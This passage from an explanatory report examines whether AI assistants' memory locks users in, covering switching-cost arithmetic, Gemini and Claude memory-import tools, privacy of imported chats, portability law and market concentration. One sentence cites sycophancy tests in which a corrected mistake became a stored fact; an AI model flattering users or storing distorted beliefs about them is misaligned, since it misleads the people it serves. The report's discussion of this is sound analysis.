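*Q* is what the rival's better quality is worth to them over the period they are planning for. *M* is what they would lose while the new assistant learned about them from scratch, *t* is the share of that loss that a transfer prevents, and *E* is the effort of moving. The table measures everything in minutes over one year and assumes that exporting data, reconnecting mail and calendars, and getting used to a new app takes an hour.

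| User | *M* | Lead needed with no transfer | Lead needed with 75% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user, memory saves 2 minutes a month, new assistant learns quickly | 3 | 63 | 61 |
| Heavy user, memory saves 30 minutes a month, new assistant learns quickly | 45 | 105 | 71 |
| Heavy user, memory saves 30 minutes a month, new assistant learns slowly | 165 | 225 | 101 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds over a wide range of values. Memory hardly matters to the light user, for whom the main obstacle is the nuisance of moving. For the heavy user whose new assistant learns quickly, a rival that saved 8 minutes a month (96 over the year) would be worth switching to only with the transfer. A transfer helps most when the new assistant would otherwise learn slowly.

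### What the import tools move

Google introduced such a transfer in March 2026. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced that Gemini could take in memories and chats from other assistants, because starting again with one that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Google was still promoting the tool in November, in Google's *ICYMI* (2026). Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* sets out the steps for moving memories:

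1. In Gemini's settings, the user copies a prompt written by Google.
2. The user pastes it into the old assistant, which writes a summary of what it knows about them.
3. The user pastes the summary into Gemini, which saves the details for later chats.

Gemini has no direct connection to ChatGPT or Claude, Android Authority notes, so to move whole conversations, the user has to download an archive from either service and upload it to Gemini. Users can upload up to five files a day, each up to 5 gigabytes, and the process can take up to a day.

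Claude's import also works by copying a summary. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to request every entry from the old assistant, with dates and the user's own words where possible, and then to ask it whether the list is complete. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now accepts chat files as well.

| Transfer | What arrives | What may be lost |
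|---|---|---|
| Memories to Gemini | A summary written by the old assistant | Anything the old assistant leaves out |
| Chats to Gemini | The text of past conversations, which Gemini can search and continue | Images, generated files and project files |
| Memories to Claude | Separate notes taken from the summary | The conversations, and personal details unrelated to work |

The list of what chats lose in a transfer comes from Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*. Anthropic warns that importing memories into Claude is experimental and may not always work.

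Asking the old assistant for a summary may recover more than copying its memory page, since assistants in the *FORGETMENOT* tests disclosed details that their pages did not display. But a summary also carries over wrong guesses. Gaertner describes a "User Onboarding Memory Log" in Google's demonstration, whose text described it as "a durable synthesis" of the user's memories. He points out that nobody wrote it, and that much of such a log is a system's interpretation of what the person meant. The new assistant receives the interpretation without the conversation behind it. In the sycophancy tests, a corrected mistake became a stored fact in the same way.

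Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have published a test of how well an assistant works after an import. Such a test would be easy to run. Volunteers could put the same requests to their old assistant and to the new one with and without the import, then rate the answers blind. In the diary trial, people were as satisfied with a short summary as with their full history, which suggests that an import could recover most of the benefit of memory for everyday conversation. For a long project, the 75% in the table looks too high because the files don't transfer.

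An import also changes who can use the data. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity log and uses them to improve its services, including by training its models. Someone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations could give Google years of them to train on in one upload. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a demonstration tool called Selective Memory that flags conversations about subjects such as health or money and lets the user remove or edit them before the transfer. It runs on the user's own computer, but users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one.

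### Proposals for memory that belongs to the user

Some researchers want to avoid these transfers by keeping the record outside any one assistant. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held that March with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business, describes a single store of memories that the user controls. Each entry would have a date, a source and a level of confidence. When an assistant needed information, separate software would check its permission, select the few relevant entries and log the access. In the workshop's example, a student who changes maths apps gives the new one only her maths results and learning preferences, so it can start at the right level on the first day.

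Earlier versions of this idea did not catch on. The workshop's report attributes this to the difficulty of running one's own storage, the shortage of compatible apps and the effort of keeping it up to date. Language models remove some of these obstacles, since people can describe their preferences in ordinary words and a model can read them. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that helps companies move users' data, argues in *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) that importing may no longer need a shared format if a model can interpret whatever file it receives. DTI has nevertheless written a shared format for chat histories, which its *AI & Data Portability* describes.

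Incentives are a harder problem than formats. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the companies best placed to build rich records of people also gain most from keeping those people from switching. A mistake in a store shared by many assistants could also spread to all of them, so the workshop's participants want the store to separate what the user said from what a model inferred.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can take their data to another service, and can have it sent directly where that is technically feasible. According to The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), an article on an unsigned website, the right covers data that people provided or that a company observed, but not what a system inferred or generated. Users could then claim their own messages but perhaps not the notes an assistant made from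 them, which a new assistant could use most quickly. Companies usually offer a download, but DTI reports in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that direct transfers remain rare, and doubts that technical difficulty can be the reason.

Google's import tool isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, so people with some of the strongest rights to move their data can't use the easiest way to bring it to Gemini. DTI also notes calls for the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act. In the United States, Utah's Digital Choice Act requires portability from social media services. A Kentucky General Assembly bill, *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026), covers AI systems directly. As introduced, it defines "contextual data" to include prompts, conversations, files and preferences, but not the company's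 trade secrets.

Compulsory data sharing could leave customers worse off. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a rival that expects to receive the established firm's data has less reason to offer low prices now. This can harm customers overall if the rival's own product is fairly strong, and within-user learning widens the range of cases in which it does. The effect works through prices, so it may be weak among free assistants, though companies also compete by giving away features.

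### How concentrated the market is

*Appendix B* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) puts ChatGPT's share of British queries to AI assistants at 90% to 100% in the last quarter of 2024, with every rival below 5%. Queries across the market grew by 30% to 40% over that quarter. The CMA collected the figures from the companies.

ChatGPT, the leader, kept growing in 2025, and so did its nearest rival, Gemini. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February and 800 million in October. Google reported about 350 million monthly Gemini users in March and 650 million in October, and both services have grown since. These figures can't give market shares, because one company counts weekly users and the other monthly users, and neither count measures how much each person uses the service. But Gemini gained about 300 million users before Google had any import tool. Many of them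 must have been new to assistants or have used Gemini alongside ChatGPT, so memory was no obstacle to them.

People who use several assistants depend less on the record any one of them keeps, but each record is then less complete. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, estimated in late 2025 that fewer than one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another of the main assistants. If that is right, most of these users had settled on one assistant, though the estimate doesn't explain why.

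Explanations for why people stay with one assistant come mostly from people who follow the industry, not from surveys of users. Android Authority says people stick with one chatbot to keep their memory and history, and Google designed its import tool on the same assumption. Accounts of why people leave give other reasons. DTI observed in early 2026 that people were choosing assistants for their values rather than performance, sometimes in quick reaction to the news. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* suggests Claude's coding ability and OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as reasons to switch, and adds that assistants work perfectly well without memory.

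### Memory compared with defaults, price and quality

Defaults probably keep more people with an assistant than memory does. In the American experiment with Bing, many people stayed with whichever search engine they had been given, though it stored little that they would miss. Assistants benefit in the same way from being built into phones or messaging apps. According to the CMA's data, in late 2024 Google displayed AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for more British queries than ChatGPT received, and users did not have to choose an assistant to see them.

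A visible improvement in quality can also draw people to an assistant quickly. Google counted more than 20 million first-time users of the Gemini app in the two weeks after it released an image-editing model in August 2025, though some may only have wanted to edit a photo. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes competition among the leading model developers as fierce, so any one company's lead may not last long. Under the switching rule, a three-month lead is worth a quarter as much as a year-long one, so fewer people will think switching worth the hour.

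Price matters more now that some free assistants carry advertising. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Ads Arrive in Europe, Starting With the Free Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in February 2026 and extended them to 31 European countries in August. The ads appear on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. A user who dislikes them can pay for a higher plan or move to a rival, but the heavy user in the table might well accept some ads rather than lose an hour and a half by switching.

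### Why companies want the data anyway

ChatGPT's ads are also one reason a company might value a record that does little for the user. OpenAI promises that advertisers never see people's chats. Users can turn off personalised ads, but on those two plans they can't turn off ads altogether. The American opt-out study found that ads earn much less when they can't draw on a person's browsing. The loss for an assistant may well be smaller, since a request such as "which running shoes should I buy?" is useful to an advertiser even if nothing is known about the person. Memory would add more when the request is vague. MediaPost's *Google Lets Users 'Import Memories' Into Gemini* (2026) told advertisers to expect a substantial impact from Google's import tool.

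Memory could also raise revenue by keeping subscribers longer. Suppose 4% of an assistant's subscribers leave each month, so the average subscriber stays for 25 months. If memory cut that rate to 3.5%, the average stay would rise to nearly 29 months and revenue per subscriber by 14%. A trial of a few hundred people would be too small to detect that half-point change. Memory could reduce cancellations even without improving the answers, because people who feel known, as they did in the DeepMind trial, may be reluctant to start again with another assistant.

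Companies also want control over the services an assistant connects to. In March 2026, Google made Personal Intelligence, which links its own services to Gemini, free for American users, according to its *Gemini Drop March 2026* (2026). Rivals can often reach such data too. ChatGPT can connect to Gmail and, since October 2026, to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar, according to MacRumors' *Google Launches Gemini Import Tool for Switching From ChatGPT* (2026). But a rival's access depends on permission from the company that owns the service. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging service, Slack, to stop companies such as Glean, which makes an AI search tool, from using the data there.

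Portable memory wouldn't solve this. A user could move every note from one assistant to another, and the new one might still be unable to open their work messages. The tasks that depend most on personal data need mail, calendars and files, so the companies that hold those could have more power to keep users than the company that stores memories of their chats.

### If assistants act for people over years

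Several researchers expect memory to become a much stronger barrier to switching. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) describe a "context flywheel", which resembles the loop between users and data in web search but runs on conversations and uploaded files. If that data stays inside one company's product, users find it increasingly hard to leave. Stanford HAI's workshop report suggests that this effect could grow as models improve, because once many companies can offer good reasoning, knowledge of the particular person becomes what is scarce. Switching would become harder if a few model developers held that knowledge.

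So far the trials give little support to this, but they tested chatting, and an assistant that acts for someone builds up a different kind of record. After two years of managing a household's bills and travel, it might have standing instructions, spending limits, the outcome of a dispute with an insurer and a list of which repair firms turned up. Suppose replacing all that would take the user 1,500 minutes. Under the switching rule, a competing assistant would then need a lead worth 1,560 minutes with no transfer, or 435 with a 75% transfer. Even with a good import tool, this person would be harder to win over than today's heavy user without one.

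Some of the record couldn't be transferred as text. The user would have to grant permissions again, log in to each account, and take time to trust a new assistant with money. But an assistant that can run a household should be able to write a thorough handover, and the new one could find much of the same information in the user's mail. Better models may also need fewer examples to learn someone's habits. It is hard to predict how difficult switching would be, because few people have depended on an agent for long.

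The barrier to switching also depends on what companies allow. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* found no significant lock-in in 2025. It explained that openness suited everyone while the market was growing, but that expensive services would eventually have to earn a return. DTI worries that companies will go back to trapping people with their own data. Google, Anthropic and Meta built their import tools while trying to win users from a larger rival. A company that already has most of the users gains less from easy switching, and the import tools work only as long as the old assistant provides the summary or file.
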